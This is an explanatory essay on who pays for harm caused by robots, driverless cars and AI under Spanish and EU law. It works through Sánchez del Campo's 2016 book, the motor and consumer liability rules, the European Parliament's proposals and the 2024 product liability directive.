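# Alejandro Sánchez del Campo on liability for harm caused by robots, driverless cars and AI

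## Who paid for damage by machines in Spain in 2016

Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet is a Spanish lawyer who writes about robots and the law as "Replicante Legal", the legal replicant. In 2016 the law publisher Aranzadi published his book *Reflexiones de un replicante legal*, which has 153 pages and fifteen chapters on the legal problems of robotics and other new technologies. *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal* (López Jiménez, 2019) describes the book's subjects, which range from autonomous weapons to the legal effects of time travel. The book's second chapter covers liability for damage caused by robots.

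Liability here means the duty to pay compensation. A robot owns nothing, and Spanish law does not recognise it as a person, so when it hurts somebody, its user, owner, maker or an insurer pays, or the victim bears the loss. Spain had no statute on damage by robots in 2016, so victims had to rely on laws written for other purposes: the Civil Code of 1889, the consumer law of 2007 and the motor liability law of 2004. In practice, these laws differ mostly in how much the victim has to prove.

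### Fault liability and the rule on animals

The general rule is Article 1902 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who harms another by an act or omission, through fault or negligence, to repair the damage. Jesús and Javier Simón Marco (2017), in *Vehículo autónomo y responsabilidad civil*, treat it as the basis for Spain's later special laws on aviation, nuclear energy, hunting, defective products and cars.

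Under fault liability, the victim normally has to prove the damage, the negligence or intent of the person sued, and the causal link between that person's conduct and the damage. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove negligence or intent. According to the coursebook *Derecho de daños*, the difference arises after a court has established who caused the harm, when it decides whether that person must pay because they acted with intent or negligence, or because a statute requires it regardless.

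A claim for harm caused by a robot can fail because the victim cannot prove negligence. Suppose somebody buys a robot lawnmower from a reputable maker, keeps its software up to date and follows the manual, and it injures a neighbour. The owner has not been careless. The neighbour could sue the maker under the same article, but would have to show what a careful engineer would have done differently, and the maker holds most of the evidence.

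Lawyers who write about robots have therefore often turned to article 1905, on animals. Whoever possesses or uses an animal pays for the harm it does, even if it has escaped or strayed, unless the harm was caused by force majeure (an outside event that nobody could have prevented) or by the injured person's own fault. The article appeals to these lawyers because an animal, like a robot, is property that moves about and does things its keeper did not choose, and because the injured person does not have to prove that the keeper was careless.

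One weakness of the analogy is that a robot, unlike a dog, is designed by a company, which may keep changing its behaviour through updates long after the sale. Article 1905 would put the whole cost on the keeper, who may understand the machine least. A court would also have had to stretch a rule about animals to cover machines. Article 1908 of the Code does mention machines, but the mention concerns explosions of machines that their owners had failed to look after properly.

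### Product liability

In 2016, Spanish law made the producer pay for damage from a defective product, without any proof of negligence. The rules were in articles 128 to 149 of the consumer law, *Real Decreto Legislativo 1/2007, de 16 de noviembre* (official state gazette, BOE, 2007). Spain took them from Directive 85/374/EEC, which the EU decided in 2024 to replace.

Liability depends on whether the product is defective. Under article 137, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect given all the circumstances, especially its presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and when it went into circulation. It is also defective if it lacks the safety that other units of the same series normally offer. A product is not defective merely because a better model appears later. Under article 139, the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal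 link.

Article 140 gives the producer several defences, two of which matter a good deal for software. The first is that the defect presumably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The second, the development risk defence, is that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Spain allows makers of cars and robots to use the development risk defence, but not makers of medicines and food.

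The law also limits compensation. Article 141 deducts 500 euros from any claim for damaged property, and these rules don't cover property that the victim uses mainly for business. It also caps what one producer owes for death and injury caused by identical products with the same defect at 63,106,270.96 euros. This cap covers all the victims of one defect together, and a programming error is the same defect in every car that runs the program.

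Victims of road accidents seldom used any of this. According to Simón and Simón, the reasons were that a driver or owner was nearly always available to pay, and that it was hard to prove a car had a real defect rather than a lack of maintenance.

### The motor liability law

Cars had their own regime, which was far more favourable to the injured. Article 1 of the BOE's *Real Decreto Legislativo 8/2004, de 29 de octubre* (2004) makes the driver liable for damage in traffic "by virtue of the risk created by driving". If someone is hurt, the driver avoids liability only by proving that the injured person alone was to blame, or that the cause was force majeure unconnected with the driving or the working of the vehicle. Vehicle defects and the breakage or failure of any part or mechanism do not count as force majeure.

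That last rule now applies to software, but Simón and Simón quote almost the same words from the motor law of 1962. The rationale is that the driver has brought a dangerous machine onto the road, and the machine's own failures are part of the danger. A cyclist hit by a car does not have to find out why the brakes failed. For damage to property, the driver's liability depends on ordinary fault.

By 2016 the law also reduced compensation for victims who were partly to blame, by up to 75 per cent depending on their share of the fault. It made no such reduction for injured children under fourteen who were not driving, unless they contributed to the harm on purpose. The Congreso de los Diputados reprinted the amended text in *Documentos comparativos y texto derogado* (2024).

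An owner who was not driving is liable in fewer cases than the driver. These are mainly cases where the owner has a relationship with the driver, such as employer and employee or parent and child. The owner can avoid liability in these cases by proving that they took all the care a sensible person would have taken to prevent the damage. The owner of an uninsured car is liable together with the driver unless the owner proves that it was stolen.

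Compulsory insurance backs both. Every owner of a motor vehicle based in Spain must insure the liability that article 1 creates, up to 70 million euros per accident for injury to people, regardless of the number of victims, and 15 million for damage to property. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot rely on policy exclusions against them beyond the few in the statute itself. The statute excludes the driver's own injuries, damage to the insured car and its load, and harm done with a stolen car.

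The Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, a public body, fills most of the remaining holes. Its statute, in the same issue of the BOE (2004), also gives it the work of winding up failed insurers and covering extraordinary risks. For road accidents it works as a compensation fund, within the limits of compulsory insurance, and pays when

- nobody can identify the vehicle (injuries, and property too if the injuries are serious);
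- the vehicle has no insurance;
- the vehicle is insured but stolen;
- the insurer is insolvent or in liquidation;
- the Consorcio and an insurer disagree about which of them must pay.

In such a disagreement, the Consorcio pays the victim first. If the insurer is found responsible, it repays the Consorcio with interest at the legal rate increased by a quarter. The victim never has to show that the person responsible cannot pay.

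### A pedestrian at a crossing

In a hypothetical case, a person in the driver's seat has switched on a car's self-driving system in a Spanish town. The software misreads a zebra crossing, and the car hits a woman walking across it. Her injuries come to 90,000 euros on the motor law's injury scale, and the crash also destroys her laptop, worth 900 euros.

In 2016 the question was still hypothetical for ordinary drivers, because members of the public could not yet use an autopilot on the road. In an analysis for the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, Ainara Rentería Tazo (GA&P, 2016) noted that Spain had rules for road trials of autonomous vehicles and, since January of that year, an instruction on remote automatic parking.

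The woman would most obviously claim against the car's insurer. She must first send it a claim, and it then has three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it will not. She has to show that the car hit her and what injuries followed, but she does not have to mention the software. The insurer could defend itself by proving that she alone was to blame, but not by showing that the car misread the crossing, because a failure of the car's own mechanisms is no excuse. GA&P came to the same result when it applied Spanish law to the Florida crash reported in July 2016, in which a car on autopilot failed to detect a lorry and the car's driver died. It concluded that the dead man's heirs would have been liable for any injuries to the lorry driver, whether or not the system had failed.

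Her claim for the laptop is harder because a claim for property damage requires negligence. On GA&P's reading, that depends on whether the person at the wheel could have overridden the system in time. That person was probably negligent if they were looking at a phone for the five seconds before the impact, but may not have been if the car gave no sign of trouble until it was too late.

She could also sue the owner if, for instance, the person in the seat was an employee making deliveries. She could sue the manufacturer too, but she would have to prove a defect. Comparing the car with others of its series would not help, since they all run the same software and would all have misread the crossing. She would have to argue that the car fell short of what people may expect from one its maker sells as able to drive itself. That case looks strong if the crossing had fresh white paint and it was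 daylight, but much weaker if the paint was worn and covered by snow. The development risk defence would probably fail, because testing can reveal this sort of error. If she won, the maker would owe her for the injuries and, after the deduction, 400 euros for the laptop. She would have three years to sue the maker, compared with one year to claim directly from the insurer, but she would need expert witnesses and has little reason to go to that trouble for her injuries.

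Article 10 of the motor law lets the insurer recover what it has paid from a third party responsible for the damage, within a year of paying. GA&P lists product liability, fault liability and even contract as possible grounds against the manufacturer or distributor. So a company that wrote bad software could, in principle, have to pay for the damage. But the insurer would have to prove a defect or some other ground of liability, which the pedestrian did not have to do. If it cannot, motor premiums cover the loss.

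GA&P also doubted whether the insurer would have to pay at all. Spanish policies covered only the risks they described, namely "normal" driving by a "driver", so they probably would not cover a crash in automatic mode. One insurer in the United Kingdom had already begun to sell a policy that expressly covered software failure, hacking and late updates. The doubt seems overstated for compulsory insurance, because an insurer cannot use that kind of policy wording to refuse to pay a victim. But it can refuse if it proves that nobody is liable under article 1, which is about drivers.

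### What autonomy changes

A car may also drive with nobody in the driver's seat, to collect its owner's shopping or pick up a passenger. Article 1 makes the driver liable, and the owner is liable mainly for damage the driver has caused. Compulsory insurance covers only liability under article 1, and the Consorcio stands in for that insurance. If the car has no driver in the legal sense, all of these could cease to apply, leaving the woman on the crossing with only article 1902 and product liability.

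A Spanish court might well have rejected that and treated whoever started the journey, or the company running the car, as the driver. Zornoza Somolinos (2020) is generally confident in existing law. He argues in *Vehículos automatizados y Derecho* that, from an engineering perspective, robotics brings little that is new to the law, and that the Geneva and Vienna road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 settle many of the doubts about automated driving. He is largely right about cars with a person in the driver's seat, as the pedestrian's easy claim for her injuries shows, but the claim of someone injured by an empty car in 2016 would have depended on how a judge interpreted the word "driver".

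The other difficulty concerns machines that learn, not only cars. An article in Telos, the Fundación Telefónica's magazine, describes advanced systems that adapt to circumstances and may even modify their own code, so that harm comes jointly from software, hardware and the way people use them. Errors are hard to detect and can arise from many changes by different teams. In *Robótica y responsabilidad civil*, Cava Cecilia (2020) concludes that such robots behave in ways that neither user nor maker can foresee and that the traditional rules for attributing liability are not enough, a conclusion Zornoza Somolinos resists.

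Engineers who examine a learning system after an accident may find no faulty code or broken part. The producer can then defend a product liability claim by arguing that the defect arose after the product went into circulation, or that no test available at the time would have revealed it. The victim can answer that the accident itself shows a defect, since a car that runs down a pedestrian on a clear crossing is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, whatever went on inside it. That answer works best where people already have a firm standard for comparison, as they do with human driving. Nobody had a comparable standard in 2016 for a robot that lifts patients or minds a child, and the motor law did not apply to such a robot. If its owner had been careful and the victim could not prove a defect, the victim bore the loss.

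## Sánchez del Campo's account of robot liability up to 2016

The seventh chapter of Sánchez del Campo's 2016 book covers social robots such as Pepper, an emotional companion that stands in the shops of the Japanese telecoms operator SoftBank. López Jiménez asks whether such robots should be left to care for children and the elderly, and leans towards yes because there are too few doctors. Using robots this way raises the question of who pays compensation if one drops a patient.

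The book's second chapter covers liability for damage by robots, along with robot personality and the idea of giving robots rights similar to those in laws against cruelty to animals. López Jiménez reports that the chapter analyses liability in detail, but he mentions only one proposal from it, the creation of test zones.

Online searches found neither the book's text nor any of Sánchez del Campo's blog posts or interviews from before 2017, so the review is the only evidence of his views at that date. López Jiménez attributes to him no opinion on whether the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user should pay, or on strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds. He also doesn't report which outside recommendations Sánchez del Campo agreed with. The review covers the whole book in seven pages, so it may have left out his opinions on these points. It does contain an argument about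 marriage that bears indirectly on whether the robot itself should pay.

### Law, data and insurers

Chapter eleven starts from the idea that technology is always ahead of the law. When the first Fords appeared on American roads a century ago, no legislator could have imagined that cars would one day drive themselves, and legislators now have to regulate cars that do. The idea is only partly right for Spain, where the motor law already covered software failure but did not provide for a car with no driver. A legislator could have closed much of that gap by stating who counts as the driver of an empty car. The gap was wider for robots off the road, because someone would first have had to choose between fault liability and strict liability.

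In chapter twelve, which contains recommendations to legislators, Sánchez del Campo calls for more open forums where experts can offer legislators views and suggestions. This advice is about procedure, and the experts would still have had to decide who should pay for harm caused by robots.

Chapter six discusses driverless cars and what big data and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network) mean for insurers. López Jiménez names the subject without giving the argument, but the connection with liability is fairly clear. A connected car can record its speed, what its sensors detected, and whether the person or the software was in control. An insurer can use these records to set premiums and, after a crash, to decide whether to claim against the manufacturer. A victim who has to prove a defect also needs the records, which the manufacturer usually holds.

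Who owns the data is therefore a practical question in a liability claim. The question comes up, without a firm answer, in López Jiménez's summary of the fifth chapter, on privacy. Later writers have concentrated on ensuring that the records exist. *La responsabilidad civil de los robots*, a law dissertation by Sanz-Magallón Delhaize (2020), reports that most authors want robots to carry a kind of black box so that experts can find out whose control failed. Japan's rules for partly automated cars require a data recorder for analysing accidents, according to Bellido's *Coches autónomos, entre la 'autopía' y la incertidumbre*, an article for the insurer MAPFRE's magazine. But a recorder helps a victim only if the law also gives her access to its data.

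### Test zones

Sánchez del Campo takes the idea of test zones from Erica Palmerini, an Italian legal scholar. He thinks it would be best to set up *zonas francas*, or free zones, following the examples of Japan and South Korea. Companies could test robots there in real conditions without breaking the law or asking the local authorities for special permits.

Real streets contain dogs, double-parked vans and people who step off the pavement without looking, and a laboratory can reproduce only some of these conditions. A company that needs a new permit for each street will probably test less, or test in another country.

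In June 2021, MAPFRE's research centre, CESVIMAP, spent several days testing ATLAS, a standard car it had automated, in real traffic on an ordinary urban route. Rodrigo Encinar, the centre's head of research and development, explained to Bellido that lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of light, can hardly distinguish a plastic container from a van, because both produce the same cloud of points. Radar waves pass through the plastic. A camera can distinguish a car from other objects but does not measure its distance accurately. CESVIMAP was therefore studying how to combine the sensors, and whether perception errors come from the design or the algorithms.

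Once tests have exposed the confusion between containers and vans, a manufacturer can hardly use the development risk defence in later claims, and insurers can begin to estimate how often such errors cause crashes. Both effects depend on the results becoming public, so a zone would help victims much less if its users kept their findings secret.

Even a well-run test zone does not settle who compensates an injured bystander. If a small delivery robot on trial in a Spanish zone, and not covered by the motor law, knocks over a cyclist and breaks her hip, the general rule of fault liability requires her to prove that somebody was negligent. The zone may make that harder, because the company needed no permit and she cannot point to the lack of one. Product liability may not help her either. Article 140 of the consumer law also protects a producer who has not put the product into circulation, which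 arguably includes the maker of a prototype that never left the company's control. She could be worse off than somebody hit by the finished robot a year later, although she never agreed to take part in an experiment.

The proposal, at least as López Jiménez relays it, leaves out that an authority can make insurance a condition of a permit. A zone without permits would need some other rule for entry, for example that every robot must carry insurance that pays injured bystanders without proof of negligence. Such a rule would fit the idea well, because the zone would then produce evidence about the cost of strict liability as well as about the robots, and there would be few enough robots for an insurer to take the risk.

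Spain had already taken a different approach to cars. In 2015 its traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico, issued an instruction that allows tests of automated cars on public roads with traffic, whereas Palmerini's scheme keeps tests in a special area. Testing on public roads exposes more people to the experiment, and most of them will not know that they are near a test car.

The instruction left the liability rules as they were. Bellido, writing after the ATLAS trial, points out that the law on motor liability and insurance still made no provision for driving without a driver. Somebody hit by an empty test car therefore faced the same argument over the word "driver" as the victim of any other empty car. The zone did not improve on the law of 2016 on this point either.

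Bellido's article offers some support for a zone without permits. It describes the requirements for authorisation at level 3 as exhaustive. At that level, the person need not supervise the car but must take over when prompted. No technical service of the Ministry of Industry could confirm that a car met all the requirements, and Spain had no vehicle certified at level 3. The article describes liability at this level as unknown in one place and as shared between car and driver in another, an inconsistency that fairly reflects the confusion on the subject. Encinar wanted liability settled so that insurers would know whether to insure the maker of the car, the maker of the sensor or the developer of the software, and whether a car might need more than one policy.

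### The RoboLaw guidelines

RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the legal and ethical problems of robotics, issued guidelines for regulators in 2014, with Palmerini as first-named author. Sánchez del Campo analyses the project in chapter twelve. López Jiménez mentions driverless cars, robot surgeons and the enhancement of the human body among its subjects. Sanz-Magallón Delhaize summarises its approach to liability, which is not specific to cars.

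The guidelines start from the position that a robot cannot be liable for harm to third parties. Its manufacturer, owner or user can be, if the cause of the robot's behaviour can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. They may also be liable because the robot counts as dangerous, or under product liability rules. Under the guidelines, legislators should balance the interests of manufacturers, users and third parties, and weigh the risks of regulation against the encouragement of innovation.

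The guidelines identify three difficulties with this. Different companies make the parts, chips and programs of an advanced robot, so it is hard to find the one responsible, and the guidelines allow for several to be held liable. Rules based on negligence or misuse assume that somebody controls the machine, which becomes less true as robots grow more autonomous. People will also use versatile robots in more settings than any manufacturer can predict. This last difficulty is less serious for a car, which has one purpose and is used on roads, than for a household robot. The number of suppliers matters a great deal for cars, as Encinar's question about insurance shows.

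Sanz-Magallón Delhaize then sets out three possible solutions from the guidelines:

- exempt the manufacturers of highly autonomous robots from liability, to encourage development;
- give the robot some form of legal personality, and move liability from the manufacturer to the robot and its user;
- make the owner strictly liable, or nearly so, up to a maximum amount.

The choice between them would matter a good deal to the pedestrian with injuries worth 90,000 euros if the car that hit her had been empty. If the law exempted the manufacturer, she would lose her product liability claim, which may be the best one she has. The exemption alone would only shift the cost of the technology to the people it injures. Sanz-Magallón Delhaize accepts that legislators would then have to find another way to compensate victims.

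Strict liability of the owner would serve her much better, because she would not have to prove negligence or a defect, or argue about who was driving. The justification is that whoever enjoys the benefits of a robot should pay for the damage it does. The owner's liability is capped because nobody can predict how much damage a robot will cause. A limit of 50,000 euros would leave her 40,000 short unless somebody else made up the difference, while a limit near the 70 million euros of Spain's compulsory motor insurance would let her recover the full amount.

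For cars this was also the smallest change to Spanish law, since owners already had to buy insurance. Its weakness is that owners cannot repair the software. The manufacturer is best able to prevent the next crash, but it has less financial reason to do so unless the owner's insurer can recover its money from it.

Sánchez del Campo presumably thought the project useful, since he included it in his chapter of advice to legislators. This doesn't show that he supported any one of these solutions, and he could hardly have supported all of them, because they place the cost on different people.

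### A crash chosen in advance

Chapter six also raises the problem of the unavoidable accident, in which a driverless car can avoid hitting a school bus full of children only by sacrificing its only occupant. López Jiménez reports the book's question, whether the algorithm should save as many lives as possible or consider who the people are, but reports no answer from the book. Francisco Javier Falcone, an engineering professor at the Public University of Navarre, told Bellido that the system should choose whatever does least harm to people, even if the person in the car suffers for it. Falcone also asked who would be liable, and whether he would have to insure a computer or an algorithm.

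Liability insurance covers somebody's duty to pay, so the law has to identify who has that duty before anyone can insure the risk. If the car has a person at the wheel when it hits the bus, the injured children can claim from the car's insurer under the motor law, whether or not the software made the right ethical choice.

If the car saves the bus, the harder claim comes from the family of the person in the car. Compulsory insurance covers passengers' injuries but not the driver's own, so the claim may depend on whether a person who was reading a newspaper while the software steered counts as the driver. If so, the family has to claim against the manufacturer and prove that the car was defective, even though it did exactly what its designers intended. A buyer might expect the car to protect the people inside it, while other road users expect it not to hit a bus, and the legal test for a defect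 does not establish which expectation should prevail.

*La responsabilidad jurídica de los programadores por los daños causados*, a paper for a conference in Madrid in September 2016, takes a much more drastic line. It concludes that Spain's traditional rules make the programmer solely and absolutely liable for damage from an autonomous agent's behaviour, and that the position is even worse when the agent has worked correctly. The paper is right that correct operation is the difficult case, such as a crash chosen in advance. But its conclusion about programmers goes too far, because the motor law lets a victim claim from an insurer, product liability falls on the producer, and under the general rule a programmer who took proper care owes nothing.

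A programmed choice differs from a human one in the time available to make it. A driver who swerves the wrong way in half a second has not necessarily been careless. A manufacturer decides months or years beforehand, for every car that runs the program, and cannot argue that nobody could have known what the car would do. A court could reasonably expect the manufacturer to have considered the alternatives and to explain its choice.

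Legislators, rather than manufacturers, could decide what the car must do. This would also affect who pays, because article 140 gives producers a defence when a defect results from compliance with mandatory rules. If the prescribed choice kills the person in the car, the manufacturer could rely on that defence, and the family might have no claim against anybody. A law that settles the ethical question would therefore also need to provide for compensation.

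### The robot as payer

Sánchez del Campo's clearest recorded opinion on the legal status of robots concerns marriage. In chapter ten he discusses the argument of Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, that the law should allow people to marry robots because people have the right to choose whom they marry. Sánchez del Campo replied that this takes things to an extreme. He saw no sense in considering marital or sexual rights of any kind, given robots' level of autonomy and ability to learn at the time and, importantly, their lack of consciousness.

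The argument works well for marriage, which requires two parties who can consent. It applies only partly to electronic personality, the proposed status that would make a robot itself liable for damage. A limited company is not conscious either, yet it owns property, takes out insurance and pays compensation. Sanz-Magallón Delhaize answers that a company, unlike a robot, is a group of people pursuing common ends, and he treats consciousness as what makes somebody a subject of the law. But he also points out that a person in a coma remains a person, which is a difficulty for that view.

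Sánchez del Campo's point about autonomy is a stronger objection here. The case for electronic personality in the RoboLaw guidelines rests on robots' growing ability to learn and adapt, which weakens the manufacturer's control over them. If the robots of 2016 had too little autonomy for anyone to take their rights seriously, there was also less reason to relieve their manufacturers of liability. This objection weakens as robots become more autonomous. López Jiménez does not report that Sánchez del Campo applied it to liability himself.

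A more lasting objection is that a robot can pay compensation only if somebody has given it assets or bought insurance for it, and that person then bears the cost. Sanz-Magallón Delhaize compares limited legal personality to the position of slaves in Roman law, with the owner answering for a failure to supervise, and finds that it still leads back to human liability. Full personality, with the robot owning property, could leave victims worse off, because a manufacturer might put 10,000 euros into the robot and treat that as the most anyone can claim.

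The comparison with animals in chapter two does not require any of this. Spanish law can punish cruelty to a dog and still make its keeper pay for the harm when it bites someone. Legislators could likewise protect robots from abuse without making the robots liable for anything.

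## Insurance, compensation funds and new product rules from 2017 to December 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament set out its own views on who should pay for damage caused by robots, in the resolution *Normas de Derecho civil sobre robótica*. It asked the European Commission to propose legislation on the subject. The resolution left most of the choices open and had no legal force, because only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind.

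### Insurance backed by a fund

The Parliament wanted the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which would place liability on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk and deal with its cons, whether or not they had been negligent. If a hospital robot drops a patient, the best-placed party might be the hospital that set the weight limit or the company that wrote the balance software, and the patient can hardly know which. The approach is therefore more useful to legislators deciding who should be strictly liable than to a victim choosing a defendant.

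To ensure that whoever was liable could pay, the Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, paid for by producers or owners. This insurance would have to cover everyone in the chain, including the programmer and the maker of the sensors, whereas motor insurance mainly covers drivers' mistakes. A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance, much as the Consorcio does for Spanish road accidents.

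Suppose Spain had 10,000 care robots, and they injured twenty people a year at an average cost of 60,000 euros. Compensation would come to 1.2 million euros a year, or 120 euros per robot before the insurers' costs and profit. If one robot in twenty had no insurance, the compensation fund would pay about one claim a year, and a levy of a little over six euros on each of the 9,500 insured robots would cover it. Victims would receive the same amount whether or not the robot was insured. The fund could then try to recover the money from the uninsured owner.

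Compulsory insurance is difficult for a new kind of robot because nobody knows its accident rate. An insurer with no records will charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse cover, and if no insurer offers cover, requiring it amounts to banning the robot. Fundación Inade, a Spanish insurance foundation, still calls compulsory cover "the obvious option" for AI risks. That is probably true for large numbers of robots doing similar work, but a prototype would need the compensation fund or a guarantee from its maker.

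The Parliament also suggested a larger role for the fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to it could have their liability limited, and a public register would link each robot to its fund. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament insisted that victims of personal injury should not receive less because a machine had hurt them. Limited liability is compatible with that only if the fund pays the difference. If the limit were 100,000 euros and the damages came to 300,000, the fund would have to pay the other 200,000.

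### The electronic person

The last option on the list was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The Parliament presented this as a long-term possibility and said that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

Méndez Serrano (2024), in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, traces interest in legal personality for robots to the need to hold someone civilly liable. The main objection remained that a robot has no assets of its own. In April 2018, La Vanguardia reported the fear that the legislation would give manufacturers an alibi.

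Supporters can reply that the law could refuse to register a robot until somebody had insured it. A robot with 10 million euros of cover would be a better defendant than a bankrupt manufacturer. The victim would also have one obvious defendant instead of having to choose among the owner, the manufacturer and the programmer.

This reply answers the point about assets but makes the new status largely unnecessary. Spanish motor law already lets a victim claim directly from an insurer without giving the car legal personality, and legislators could extend that right to robots. Legal personality would add something only if it replaced the liability of the people behind the machine, which is what its critics feared. A maker that owed nothing beyond its premium would also have less reason to fix a fault, unless the insurer raised the premium after each accident.

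The idea made no progress in EU law. Pérez Escolar (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, describes it as now discarded at EU level.

### Operators, and a proposal that failed

By October 2020 the Parliament itself saw no need for AI systems to have legal personality. It proposed a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to have insurance. An operator could be the business that used the system and benefited from it, or the company that kept it running with data and technical support. If there were several operators, the victim could claim the full amount from any of them. For other AI systems, the operator would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault.

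This would have helped the patient dropped by a care robot, if the robot was on the list of high-risk systems. But the Parliament capped compensation for death and injury at two million euros for a single operation of the system, whereas Spanish motor insurance covers 70 million. Two million is enough for 22 people with injuries like those of the pedestrian on the zebra crossing, but not for everyone on a crowded bus.

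Sánchez del Campo discussed AI and the law in the third episode of Hugo Martins's podcast *Laws and Chaos*, probably after 8 June 2021, when Martins released the second episode. According to its short description, the conversation ranged from the legal classification of AI to killer robots. The description does not mention compensation, and no other statement of his from 2017 onwards has been found.

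In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that kept national rules on fault and made them easier to use, instead of taking up strict liability for operators. Suppose a care home ignored the instructions for an AI system that detects falls, and a resident fell and lay on the floor all night. She would still have had to prove that the home was negligent. But if the negligence was reasonably likely to have affected what the system did, the court would have presumed that it had. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

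The proposal was still pending when *Responsabilidad civil por daños derivados de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (López Sánchez, 2024) examined liability for AI in social services. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. National law therefore still governs claims against the people and businesses that use AI. In Spain, the resident would have to rely on the general rule of fault liability.

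### The new product liability directive

The EU's Parliament and Council did agree on new rules for producers. *Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products and will matter for years, because many cars stay on the road for more than a decade.

Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as a live traffic feed for a navigation system, counts as a component. The rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a carmaker that builds such software into a car is liable for the car.

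A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, its effect on other connected products and its cybersecurity. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

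A car that has learned to edge through occupied crossings can be defective even if no engineer finds an error in it. This complicates Núñez Zorrilla's claim, in *Propuesta de regulación del régimen de la responsabilidad civil derivada de accidentes*, that a car's AI can cause damage through what it has learned, without any error or defect in the system.

A producer can no longer escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these were within the producer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a car has that control, but it has a defence if the owner refuses to install a safety update.

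The development risk defence survives in a narrower form. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control. Suppose a company sells a car in 2027, and in 2029 its fleet data reveal that the software confuses wheelchairs with shopping trolleys. The company cannot defend a claim over a crash in 2030 by pointing to the state of scientific knowledge in 2027. Member states may keep existing exceptions to the defence, such as Spain's for medicines and food, and may add new ones for particular products if the public interest justifies them. Spain could therefore deny the defence to makers of driverless cars.

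Besides the manufacturer of the finished product, a victim can sue the maker of a defective component, including a software company. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to

- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative;
- the company that stores, packs and dispatches the product, if there is no importer or representative in the EU;
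- the distributor, if it does not identify one of these or its own supplier within a month of being asked;
- an online platform, if it presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think the platform itself is supplying it.

If several parties are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the whole amount. If none can pay, member states may use existing compensation funds or create new ones, preferably without public money. The fund that the Parliament suggested in 2017 therefore remains optional.

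The victim still bears the burden of proof, but she gets more help meeting it. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

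Disclosure alone might not help much with AI. Núñez Zorrilla warns that a car's black box gives few clues to the cause of an accident when even experts cannot explain why the algorithm acted as it did. The directive deals with this through another presumption. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can then try to prove the opposite. This is the most important change for robots that learn, because the maker now bears much of the risk that nobody can explain the machine. How much of that risk it bears will depend on what judges accept as "likely" and "excessively difficult".

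The 500-euro deduction for damaged property disappears, and so does the ceiling on compensation for identical products with the same defect. Spain's ceiling was 63 million euros, enough to cover about 700 injury claims of 90,000 euros each. Victims can also claim for the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Cuatrecasas' *Nueva Directiva sobre responsabilidad por productos defectuosos* notes that psychological injury is expressly included, though it must be medically recognised.

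### Spain's new product law

Spain must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Carrasco Perera (2024), a professor of civil law, explains that this means changing articles 128 to 146 of the consumer law. Spain has little freedom over the content, because member states may not give either more or less protection than the directive does, except where it allows this. *Liability for defective products* (2025), an article by Spanish scholars in the law journal InDret, includes a proposal for the Spanish text.

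As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that Spain has passed a law transposing the directive. The law firm Garrigues listed it among those that Spain had to transpose during 2026. The consumer ministry's draft law on sustainable consumption will not transpose it, since the draft's *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo* (2025) names two other directives.

A delay would matter to victims because they cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. Spanish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed. That might let them treat software as a product or take later updates into account, but it would hardly let them remove the 500-euro deduction, which the statute states explicitly. Anyone who lost money because of the delay could in principle claim it from the Spanish state, but few people would sue over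 500 euros.

### Cars without drivers

Spain also reformed its motor liability law in July 2025, through Law 5/2025, mainly to apply an EU directive on motor insurance. The reform redefined motor vehicles by speed and weight and introduced compulsory insurance for light personal vehicles such as electric scooters. It did not create a separate liability regime for driverless cars. It also does not help a cyclist knocked over by a small delivery robot that moves at walking pace, because a motor vehicle must be able to exceed 25 kilometres an hour, or 14 if it weighs more than 25 kilograms.

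The Interior Ministry had meanwhile published a draft decree on automated driving, *Real Decreto por el que se modifican el Reglamento General de Circulación* (2024). It would allow fully automated vehicles on public roads within the conditions for which their makers designed them. While the driving system is active, it would count as the driver under listed traffic rules. The system's "holder" would have to ensure that the car obeys those rules. The holder appears to be the company behind the system, since the draft requires it to report the car's operating conditions and allows for it to certify its own system.

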